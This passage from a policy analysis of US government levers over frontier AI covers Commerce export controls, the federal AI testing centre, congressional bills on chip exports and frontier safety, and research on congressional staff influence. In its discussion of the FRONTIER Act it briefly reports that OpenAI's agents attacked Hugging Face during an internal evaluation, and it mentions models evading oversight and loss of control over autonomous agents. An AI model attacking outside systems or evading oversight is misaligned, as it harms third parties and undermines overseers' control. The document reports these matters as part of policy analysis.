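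Their legal dispute was about what counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS had previously decided that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a rival might send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the order's legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

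Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on security for these and future models and to report malicious use, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Commerce had stopped a frontier model faster than any testing law could have, but had no published standard for doing so. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write one if the government means to switch models on and off.

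### The Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The office that tests frontier models is also in Commerce, but it has no power to order anything of the kind. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under Biden's executive order on AI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's instruction to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

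Lutnick presented the first renaming as a break with regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. However, the institute's standards had been voluntary, and its main work continued. The centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessing foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre must also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which could conflict with its testing work because its findings might support such regulation.

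Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI all work with the centre, some by submitting unreleased models. Its scientists look for weaknesses and report what they find, but the developer may release the model anyway. The June 2026 order gave the centre a place in the government's review of frontier models but left the release decision with the developer.

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, although the models it tests had become far more capable. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which describes the centre as tiny. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre needs more money because the experts it wants can easily earn more in industry. He would like to recruit them for temporary "tours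 of duty".

The executive order under which the centre began is no longer in force, and no statute specifically protects the centre, so a Commerce secretary can rename, redirect or neglect it. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish it in law. The text that the House Science Committee (2026) released in June would give the secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, the centre's fourth name. The committee unanimously approved the bill with $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew what the centre required.

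The centre's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2024 the Biden administration appointed Paul Christiano to oversee its tests of models. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) also lists an operating chief from another Commerce agency and a Stanford political scientist. In April 2026 the Trump administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports.

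By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of closer ties think the centre could gain prominence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because an office that can only persuade needs access to powerful people, and that access makes it depend on them. Regular publication would let outsiders notice if the findings began to change, so the halt in the centre's reports is more worrying than the planned move.

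### Other departments and agencies

Several other bodies hold a lever that Commerce lacks.

| Body | Lever over AI risk | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Decides which AI the armed forces buy and how they use it | It wants powerful military systems as well as safe ones |
| Energy Department | Runs supercomputers and the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff can recognise secret weapons knowledge in a model's answers | It does not license commercial models |
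| CISA | Orders civilian agencies to repair weak systems and advises the owners of power grids and networks | It can mostly only advise private companies |
| Intelligence agencies | Gather secret information about foreign AI programmes and test models for classified dangers | Outsiders cannot check their findings |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigates and sues companies for unfair, deceptive or anticompetitive conduct | It usually acts after the conduct has begun |

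The Defense Department, which Trump gave the additional title Department of War in September 2025, influences AI developers because it is a large customer. It can use that influence to oppose safeguards as well as to support them. Early in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed about using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein considers the label legally dubious, and Anthropic was fighting it in court in June. If a company loses military business for keeping a restriction, its competitors have a reason to drop theirs.

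The Energy Department's influence comes from its expertise and equipment. Federal departments spent about $1 billion on AI-enabled supercomputing in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. Such machines let government scientists study large models without borrowing a developer's computers.

CISA is short of staff. It had lost about 1,000 of its roughly 3,200 employees by June 2025, and the number of field advisers who help local organisations fell from 164 to about 97, as TechTarget's *News brief* reported. The June 2026 order then gave the agency more work.

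Among the intelligence agencies, the National Security Agency has the most direct influence because it decides which models qualify for review before release. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety mainly as a national-security matter favours secrecy and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed report on how a model helps to build a weapon could itself help someone build one, but that does not justify hiding whether a model passed.

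The Federal Trade Commission has no AI safety law to enforce, but the general ban on deceptive practices may cover some safety promises. If a developer publicly promises outside audits and skips them, the commission can argue that the company misled its customers. The promises in the September accord could become partly enforceable this way. The commission has already pursued companies over false claims about "AI-powered" products and over algorithms trained on illegally obtained data.

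The Federal Trade Commission is inquiring into safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, and its investigators can demand internal documents that a testing agreement might never cover. For a first offence, the commission generally negotiates an order instead of imposing a fine, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he works on White House policy towards the companies his staff are investigating.

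### Civil servants and political appointees

Roughly 4,000 political appointees oversee more than two million civilian employees. Appointees set priorities, sign rules and settle disputes between offices. Civil servants draft the rules, assess licence applications, run tests and advise on what the law allows. In practice the division is less clear, because an appointee with many decisions to make may adopt whatever a civil servant has drafted.

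In the H200 case, the president chose the policy and an appointee, Kessler, was responsible for implementing it. Career licensing staff could influence which buyers received chips and on what conditions, but not whether China could receive any. At the testing centre, scientists decide how to measure a model's ability to find software flaws, but their superiors can decide whether to publish the score. Technical staff have the most influence when a decision depends on a measurement that their superiors cannot easily make or dispute.

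Civil servants who give unwelcome advice have usually had legal protection. Once they complete a probationary period, a manager who wants to dismiss them must give notice and reasons and let them reply, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body. A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, removes these protections from career posts that influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026 and estimated that it could cover about 50,000 positions, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce. A post moves into the category only if the president issues a further order.

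Officials who draft regulations or have wide discretion over how an agency uses its powers fit the category most clearly. A BIS official who writes chip rules could therefore be at risk, while an engineer who only runs tests has a stronger case for being excluded. The administration argues that slow dismissal procedures protect poor performers and let staff obstruct an elected president's policies. Unions have challenged the change in court, and opponents fear that officials will stop reporting facts their superiors dislike. The rule forbids dismissing people for their party or personal loyalty, but agencies are to enforce that ban themselves, so an official who suspects a political motive may have to complain to the department that dismissed them.

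Trump created an earlier version of Schedule Policy/Career, called Schedule F, in October 2020. Biden abolished it three months later, before agencies had moved many staff into it. A future president could also abolish the current version, though repealing the final rule would take longer.

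## The US Congress

Congress can put AI policy into law, which no later president can revoke alone, but it rarely does. By September 2026, its members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None had become a law requiring developers to test frontier models.

### From a draft to a law

Any member can introduce a bill, usually after lawyers in the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel have drafted the text. The bill then goes to the committee that covers its subject. Most bills go no further because the chair never schedules them. If the chair schedules one, committee members debate and amend it at a meeting called a markup, then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

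In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. The Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, sets the terms of debate for major bills. For the fiscal 2026 defence bill, the committee proposed a "structured rule" with one hour of general debate (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Report 119-255*). Under such a rule, members can offer only the amendments the committee has selected. A majority of the House can force a vote on a stalled bill by signing a discharge petition, but members of the majority party are usually reluctant to defy their leaders.

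In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule. Opponents of a bill can keep debate going, a tactic called the filibuster, until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The two chambers must then pass identical text, so negotiators from both settle the differences and each chamber votes again. The president then signs or vetoes the bill.

A stand-alone AI bill therefore normally needs the consent of a House chair, the House leadership, a House majority, a Senate chair, the Senate majority leader, 60 senators and the president. Many bills that reach a vote are never meant to become law, and Gray and Jenkins (2022) point out in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes* that many recorded votes each year are on bills with no chance of doing so. A member's vote for an AI safety bill that everyone expects to fail is thus weak evidence of how they would vote if it could pass.

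### Committees, leaders and appropriators

AI has no committee of its own, so a provision's subject determines which chairs can block it.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for commercial models | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| NIST and its AI testing centre | Science, Space and Technology | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
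| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing and Urban Affairs |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Liability in federal courts | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| CISA and civilian cybersecurity | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Agencies' annual budgets | Appropriations | Appropriations |

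Most members have little control over this process. They can sponsor bills, question witnesses and offer amendments, but they need a chair or a leader to give them time. The House Armed Services Committee considered about 900 amendments to the fiscal 2027 defence bill in 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate* (2026). That is less than a minute each, so members must have settled most of them before the meeting. Someone who wants an AI provision in such a bill has to persuade the chair or the senior member of the other party well before the committee meets.

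Appropriators, the members who write the annual spending bills, have a separate influence because a law that authorises spending usually doesn't provide the money. The agency gets it only through an appropriation. Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 NDAA Highlights* notes that the Pentagon looks to the Armed Services committees more for policy guidance than for funding. The House Science Committee's bill would authorise twice the AI testing centre's present budget, but the centre would get the increase only if appropriators provided it.

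Appropriators can also depart from the president's priorities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost exactly the defence total he requested, about $1.07 trillion, but proposes $92 billion more than his discretionary request for areas such as munitions, drones and shipbuilding. AI testing needs only a tiny fraction of these sums, so a few appropriators could probably secure it without a dispute over the whole budget.

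Congress has passed a defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), every year for the last half century. The bill sets military policy, and this year's version includes a pay rise for the armed forces, which few members want to vote against. A provision in the NDAA does not need separate floor time or its own 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can reject it only by vetoing the whole bill. But the provision's sponsors depend on the small group of leaders and chairs who decide what goes into the final text.

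### Chip exports in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Members who wanted to keep advanced technology from China had three bills ready long before the final negotiations. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do in the form that negotiators accepted in December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from renting such chips in foreign data centres.
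- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January to advance the AI OVERWATCH Act (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but the Act did not become law. In July, the managers of the Senate defence bill planned to include all three measures in a package of amendments, which gave the sponsors a possible route to passage, according to a news item in the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). But the House passed its own version of the defence bill that month without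 chip limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version by 18 to 9 in June (MeriTalk), and that bill had gone no further by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The decision therefore moved to private talks over a single final text. Negotiators can drop provisions at this stage even when both chambers support them. Both chambers' bills for fiscal 2027 contained "right to repair" provisions, which would let the armed forces fix more of their own equipment. But the House Armed Services chair, Mike Rogers, doubted that major reforms would survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Supporters of chip controls had already lost at this stage in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying campaign that removed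 the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

According to Lau and colleagues, the politics changed in November 2026, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with the alleged Chinese spy from Megaspeed. In their account, he resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, and he has testified that he never believed she was a spy. They describe House Speaker Mike Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and Senate majority leader John Thune as all backing chip restrictions. This sequence fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows well, because the scandal created an opportunity for bills that specialists had already written.

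Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, was the last person who had to agree. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that he signalled support for the first time on December 3. According to Eastland's sources, House and Senate leaders had already approved adding the measures, and the texts came through with minimal changes. One change would let equipment makers service restricted machines in China with US permission, whereas earlier wording would have banned such servicing.

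As of December 4, 2026, the three measures were set to go into the final defence bill, but negotiators had not released the text, and both chambers still had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. The administration had taken no official position by the end of November, according to *Trump dan Kongres AS Bersitegang Soal Ekspor Cip Nvidia* (2026), an Indonesian article that draws on The Hill. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he seems unlikely to veto the bill over that ban, though he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefer to keep their discretion over trade.

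The effect may be smaller than the publicity suggests. H200 chips are one generation older than Blackwell, so by Eastland's description Commerce could still license the sales that angered Congress. Accounts of the ban's length also differ. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would have made it permanent. The bill as introduced instead gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block them by enacting a joint resolution. But a president can veto a joint resolution, and so could usually protect a sale they wanted. A statutory ban avoids that weakness for as long as it lasts.

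The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that these laws would stop presidents from trading chip controls away in negotiations. It also gives the strongest objection, which Huang repeated under questioning, that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to grow and improve its chips. The strength of that objection depends on how quickly Huawei can increase production without the best foreign machines, not on the scandal. This is also why the MATCH Act matters to supporters of the ban.

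### Vote arithmetic after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. By December 1 they had 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 and at least 259 House seats to 173, with three House seats in neither total. If every Democrat supports an AI bill, it will pass the House easily but need four Republican votes in the Senate to end a filibuster.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 House seats, Democrats would need votes from 31 Republican representatives, as well as 11 Republican senators. Certain tax and spending measures can avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, but testing requirements would probably not qualify, and the president could still veto the bill.

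Voters have given both parties a reason to act on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That answer combines concerns about AI's risks with concerns about electricity prices and local building disputes, so it is poor evidence of support for any particular safety rule.

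Congress has already passed a bipartisan act on electricity, which Trump signed on December 3. It speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own supply, according to the Associated Press's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The president wanted faster construction and members of both parties wanted to protect household bills, and the act did both. A frontier safety bill would need a similar exchange, but it is less obvious what the White House would want in return.

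### Rival plans for frontier AI

The main proposals differ over when someone may intervene. Some would act before release, others during an emergency or after harm.

| Proposal | Duty on developers | When intervention comes | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety | When the commerce secretary finds "an imminent catastrophic risk" | House bill, which Trahan is revising |
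| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down | When a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, on the homeland security secretary's order | Proposed bill |
| Cantwell framework | Meet enforceable standards that NIST develops, and report incidents | Before release, through an independent audit | Six principles |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Pay for harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it | After harm, in court | Discussion draft |
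| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Pause advanced development and never release superintelligence | Immediately, until a new federal agency exists | Bills in both chambers |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a 269-page discussion draft in June. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan had to cover the security of model weights and the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day. A year of maximum fines would total $365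 million, a severe penalty for a company near the revenue threshold but much less so for the largest developers.

The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Its emergency power would cover a company's development and internal use of a model as well as its public release. The wider coverage matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and an audit timed for release might have come too late. The Act would also give Commerce a published standard for stopping a model, which the department lacked when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. "Imminent" is still a demanding standard, since officials may learn of a danger only after an incident has begun.

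A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would be simpler to apply, but it would work only on systems the developer controls, not on copies of the model that someone had already downloaded or stolen. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require tests earlier, and it has a political advantage because she is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her list of reportable incidents includes loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. But her framework is a set of principles, and it leaves open the hardest drafting choices, such as which models to cover and who pays the auditors.

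In November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would expand incident reporting, add audits of recursive self-improvement and leave states free to enforce stricter laws. Obernolte had not signed on by the end of the month, and Politico reported that she might proceed without him. National Law Review lists the bill among those that benefit from the filibuster because they have support from both parties. A stronger version could lose that advantage. The old version will expire with this Congress in January, so Trahan will have to decide which allies she wants when she reintroduces the bill.

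### The dispute over an AI committee

Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's AI work. Senator Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint panel of both chambers. Under his plan, the existing committees would continue with urgent bills while the panel worked on proposals that fall under more than one committee. The Senate would also move faster on bills that had broad support in committee.

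Supporters of a special committee argue that AI issues are spread across many existing committees. In the Senate, a bill that combined model testing, export controls and liability could involve Commerce, Banking and Judiciary, and no single chair would be responsible for the whole bill. A dedicated committee could also keep expert staff between crises. Opponents say a new committee would complicate work already under way. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

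The chairs' objection could be right even though it serves their own interests. A panel that had to approve bills in addition to the existing committees would create another veto point, while one that could only investigate and recommend would avoid that problem but still depend on the other chairs. The House select committee on China has worked in the second way, using investigations and publicity to press other committees and the administration. Van Hollen's plan seems closer to that model. He also wants faster floor votes, which would address a delay that neither kind of committee could fix.

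The leaders have not settled the matter. Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a House panel. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer had not given his view. House members have meanwhile formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members. It plans to assess serious incidents quickly and inform Congress's response, but as an informal group it cannot compel anyone to testify.

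### Influence without a new law

Committees can change what officials and companies do before any bill passes. In early December, four members of Congress questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. A committee summary says Commerce had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia then sought comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies. Kessler, Commerce's export-control chief, asked Teter to relay the companies' views to US agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Commerce defended its contacts with licence applicants as longstanding practice. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies' suggestions changed the conditions, but the public would probably not have known about the suggestions without the committee.

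The prospect of hearings can influence companies too. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before Huang's public Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its processors for government audits. The pending Chip Security Act also gave Nvidia a reason to do this, so the decision cannot be attributed to the hearing alone.

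House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request for now, but from January the same members can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. If someone refuses to comply, the chamber can hold them in contempt, but criminal prosecution depends on the Justice Department, which the president oversees, and civil lawsuits can take years. Subpoenas are therefore less reliable against officials the president wants to protect.

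Committees can also give agencies instructions in the reports that accompany bills. *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026), from the Association of Old Crows, a society of electronic-warfare specialists, describes an instruction to survey military training courses. That instruction did not depend on the final negotiations over the defence bill. Such instructions generally lack the force of law, but agencies tend to follow them because they need the same committees' support the next year. A chair could use one to request a regular report on frontier model tests.

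Appropriators have stronger control because they can attach conditions to an agency's funding or forbid the agency to spend it on a particular activity. Both have to pass with the spending bill and usually last only a year unless Congress renews them.

The Senate also confirms department heads and many officials below them, including the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. A nominee needs a simple majority, so 56 Democrats could reject one without Republican help. They could also ask a nominee to commit before the vote to, for instance, publishing the testing centre's results. Congress has less influence over the many White House advisers who do not need confirmation, and the president can often fill a vacancy temporarily with an acting official.

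### How long laws last

If Congress passes few AI laws, whether one is worth years of work depends partly on how long it would last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has studied more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. He compared measures that passed by no more than 2.5 percentage points with measures that failed by no more than 2.5 points. The two groups had similar support to begin with, so later differences between them probably come from the vote itself.

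A century later, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrowly rejected ones. Passing a policy raised its chance of being in force by roughly 40 percentage points. He found little sign that people had changed their minds or that passing a policy had built support for it. The better explanation was that people's attention had moved elsewhere, so nobody made the effort to repeal what had passed or revive what had failed.

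The result strengthens the case for legislation, though AI differs from the policies in his sample. He found less persistence for measures that affected more people or received more news coverage before the election cycle, and AI measures are likely to do both. He also has less data on Congress. It shows a similar overall pattern, but bills that fail there often pass later in a weaker form, so winning the first time makes less difference.

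A statute can also remain in force after technology has made it irrelevant. A ban on Blackwell-level chips will matter less once those chips are several generations old, and an 18-month limit could end the ban sooner. Freitas-Groff mentions separate research that found a low repeal rate for executive orders too, so presidential measures are not necessarily short-lived, but the next president did revoke Biden's AI order. The research also does not show whether another president would have adopted the same policy anyway.

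Bad rules persist as much as good ones, which strengthens the argument for light regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects Trump's veto to rule out heavy-handed bills and sees an opportunity for lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is a plausible forecast of what can pass before 2029. A duty to report incidents would place little burden on developers and give Congress better information for later decisions.

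A weak law could also last for decades. If Congress passed one and attention moved on, as it did after most of the referendums, members might not strengthen it until after a disaster. Under Cantwell's approach, NIST would write the technical standards and could update them without a new vote in Congress, but a later administration could also loosen them. Congress could limit that risk by putting the duties to test and report in the statute and leaving only the technical thresholds to NIST.

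## How much individual staff and officials change outcomes

Aides usually draft the bills that members of Congress introduce, and department staff decide licence applications that their heads seldom read. A staff member's *counterfactual effect* is the difference they make compared with whoever would otherwise have held the post. An aide who drafts a bill has no such effect if any competent aide would have drafted the same one. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for people who work on AI risk. The closest evidence concerns congressional aides and the officials who buy goods for governments.

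### The selection problem

The selection problem tends to make staff look more important than they are, because effective politicians may also attract better staff. Suppose one House member employs an aide with twelve years' experience and gets six bills through committee, while another employs a recent graduate and gets two through. The experienced aide may explain the gap, but it could also arise because the first member is more effective and attracted a better aide, even if the aide contributed nothing.

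There is some evidence that House members already choose aides who suit them. In their July 2025 working paper *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, Kao and Ji simulated roughly 10 million swaps of legislative aides between offices and found only 897 that would have left both offices better off. This result depends on an assumed cost of $50,000 for each extra bill.

Researchers can partly isolate an individual's effect on outcomes by comparing the same politician across different years, following aides who change jobs, using unplanned events, or checking whether the supposed effect also appears where it should not.

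### Experienced aides in the House

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used records of all personal staff in the House from 1994 to 2013. It measured each member's success with the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which counts how many of the member's own bills reach each stage from introduction to law and gives more weight to important bills. The average score in each two-year Congress is 1.

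More experience among legislative aides, a larger legislative staff and a bigger budget for that staff each made no clear difference to the average member's score. Committee chairs, however, scored about 0.7 points higher when their aides had five more years of combined experience. One point is roughly equivalent to steering one more significant bill into law. First-term members gained about 11 per cent, but their average score was only 0.6, so this was less than 0.07 points, about a tenth of the chairs' gain. Second-term members also benefited, but the effect faded in later terms.

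The longest-serving aide in each office seems to matter more than other aides. Members whose longest-serving aide had five more years of experience scored about 17 per cent higher, with a margin of error from 5 to 29 per cent. The difference was 36 per cent for chairs and 14 per cent for other members.

Crosson and colleagues compared each member with the same member in other Congresses, so that a representative's lasting talent or interest in lawmaking could not distort the result. This doesn't work for new members, who have no earlier record to compare, although the researchers write that it deals with selection in all their findings. The estimates for new members compare different people, and a newcomer who cares about passing laws may both hire a veteran staffer and work harder on bills. The results for chairs are safer, though a chair who expects a busy two years might also hire a veteran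 in preparation.

Staff experience also matters less than the member's position. In the same data, becoming a committee chair raised a member's score by about 3.3 points, nearly five times the gain from five more years of staff experience.

### Following aides from one office to another

Comparing offices before and after an aide moves between them is a better test of the aide's effect. If the old office then produces fewer bills and the new one produces more, the aide was probably productive. Kao and Ji applied this reasoning to House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which covered 732 representatives and about 15,000 personal staff, around 2,800 of whom moved between offices.

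Staff explain 40 per cent or more of the gap in bills introduced between the more and less productive halves of the House, according to the study's main estimates. That figure covers whole teams, so it does not mean that one aide can change an office's output by 40 per cent. The median aide in the study contributed almost nothing to bills, since many personal staff answer letters, handle the press or help constituents, but a few aides contributed as much as a representative.

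Staff explained 49 per cent of the gap in bills introduced (in the simplest version of the analysis), but only 20 to 25 per cent of the gap in bills that left committee or passed the House, and about 40 per cent for bills that became law. The share was probably lower in the middle stages because committee staff and party leaders take over then.

Aides might have moved to offices that were already improving, which would also be selection. Kao and Ji found no sign of this in the quarters before a move. They also looked at moves that aides had less choice about, such as those after a member lost an election. This gave a staff share of 85.5 per cent, but the estimate is so uncertain that they use it only as a rough check. Another version, which included aides who never moved, gave about 65 per cent. Given this range, 40 per cent is better read as a cautious estimate than a precise one.

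The measure of output counts every bill that a member co-sponsored on the day it was introduced, even if the member's staff drafted little of it. Some aides who look productive may therefore be good at finding bills to join.

An office's output changed in the quarter an aide arrived, and the aide's effect disappeared in the quarter they left. Aides apparently influence legislation through the work they do and leave no lasting habits in the office, though a law they helped to pass can outlast them. The average aide stays in Congress for just over two years, about the length of one Congress, and the more productive ones tend to leave sooner.

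### Senior and junior staff

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan asked whether two House members who had employed the same aide became more alike than their party, seniority and committee posts would predict. They covered seven Congresses, from 1997 to early 2011. They classed chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar managers as senior staff. Policy staff were mainly legislative assistants and lawyers.

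The table gives their combined estimates. A value of 0.043 means that if the members linked to a representative scored one point higher on average, the representative's expected score would be 0.043 points higher.

| Staff who worked for both members | Similarity in effectiveness | Similarity in voting |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 0.043 | −0.003 |
| Senior and policy staff | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Lower-level staff | −0.016 | 0.006 |
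| Senior staff who made the move later | 0.027 | Not tested |

Only the estimates of 0.043 and 0.028 are reliably above zero. Senior staff seem to take some skill in advancing bills with them when they change offices, while the link with voting appears only when policy staff are included. This fits their jobs, since managers negotiate with other offices and party leaders, and policy staff advise on hundreds of votes.

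The last two rows check for selection, meaning that similar people may simply find each other. Lower-level staff may also prefer members like their previous employers, but they have little say over bills or votes. Selection alone should therefore make the members they link resemble each other too, and those members did not. The second check is less reassuring because members who would later share a senior aide already had an estimated similarity of 0.027, before the aide could have influenced the new office. That estimate is not distinguishable from either zero or 0.043. Montgomery and Nyhan accept that they cannot rule selection out.

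The effect is also small. The paper illustrates it with the Congress of 2003 and 2004, in which a committee chair's success added about 0.44 points in total to the success of linked members. That Congress had the strongest link of the seven, more than four times the combined estimate, and two others had slightly negative estimates.

None of these three House studies covers committee staff, a serious gap because staff write and negotiate much of the text that chairs bring forward. Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that Senate committees were more productive when their senior staff had more years of experience, but less productive when their other staff did. Experience is unlikely to make junior staff worse at their jobs. Perhaps they stay longest on committees that offer few promotions or little interesting work, so their long service results from a committee being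 unproductive rather than causing it. The link between senior staff experience and productivity may not be causal either, since a busy committee may find it easier to keep its senior staff.

These results suggest that influence does not depend on seniority alone. Kao and Ji found that legislative assistants and legislative directors produced three to four times as many bills as staff in other jobs, including non-legislative ones, while chiefs of staff produced only about a third as many. Aides produced fewer bills after being promoted to chief of staff. Kao and Ji also found no clear benefit from an aide's years of service.

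The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A chief of staff who spends three months persuading a committee chair to take up one bill adds nothing to the number of bills introduced, but may raise the member's effectiveness score considerably. The chief also has to run the office, which leaves less time for legislation. A legislative post seems more useful than its rank suggests for someone who wants to shape the text of an AI bill, though the senior post is probably better for persuading others to advance it.

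### Influence over a member's positions

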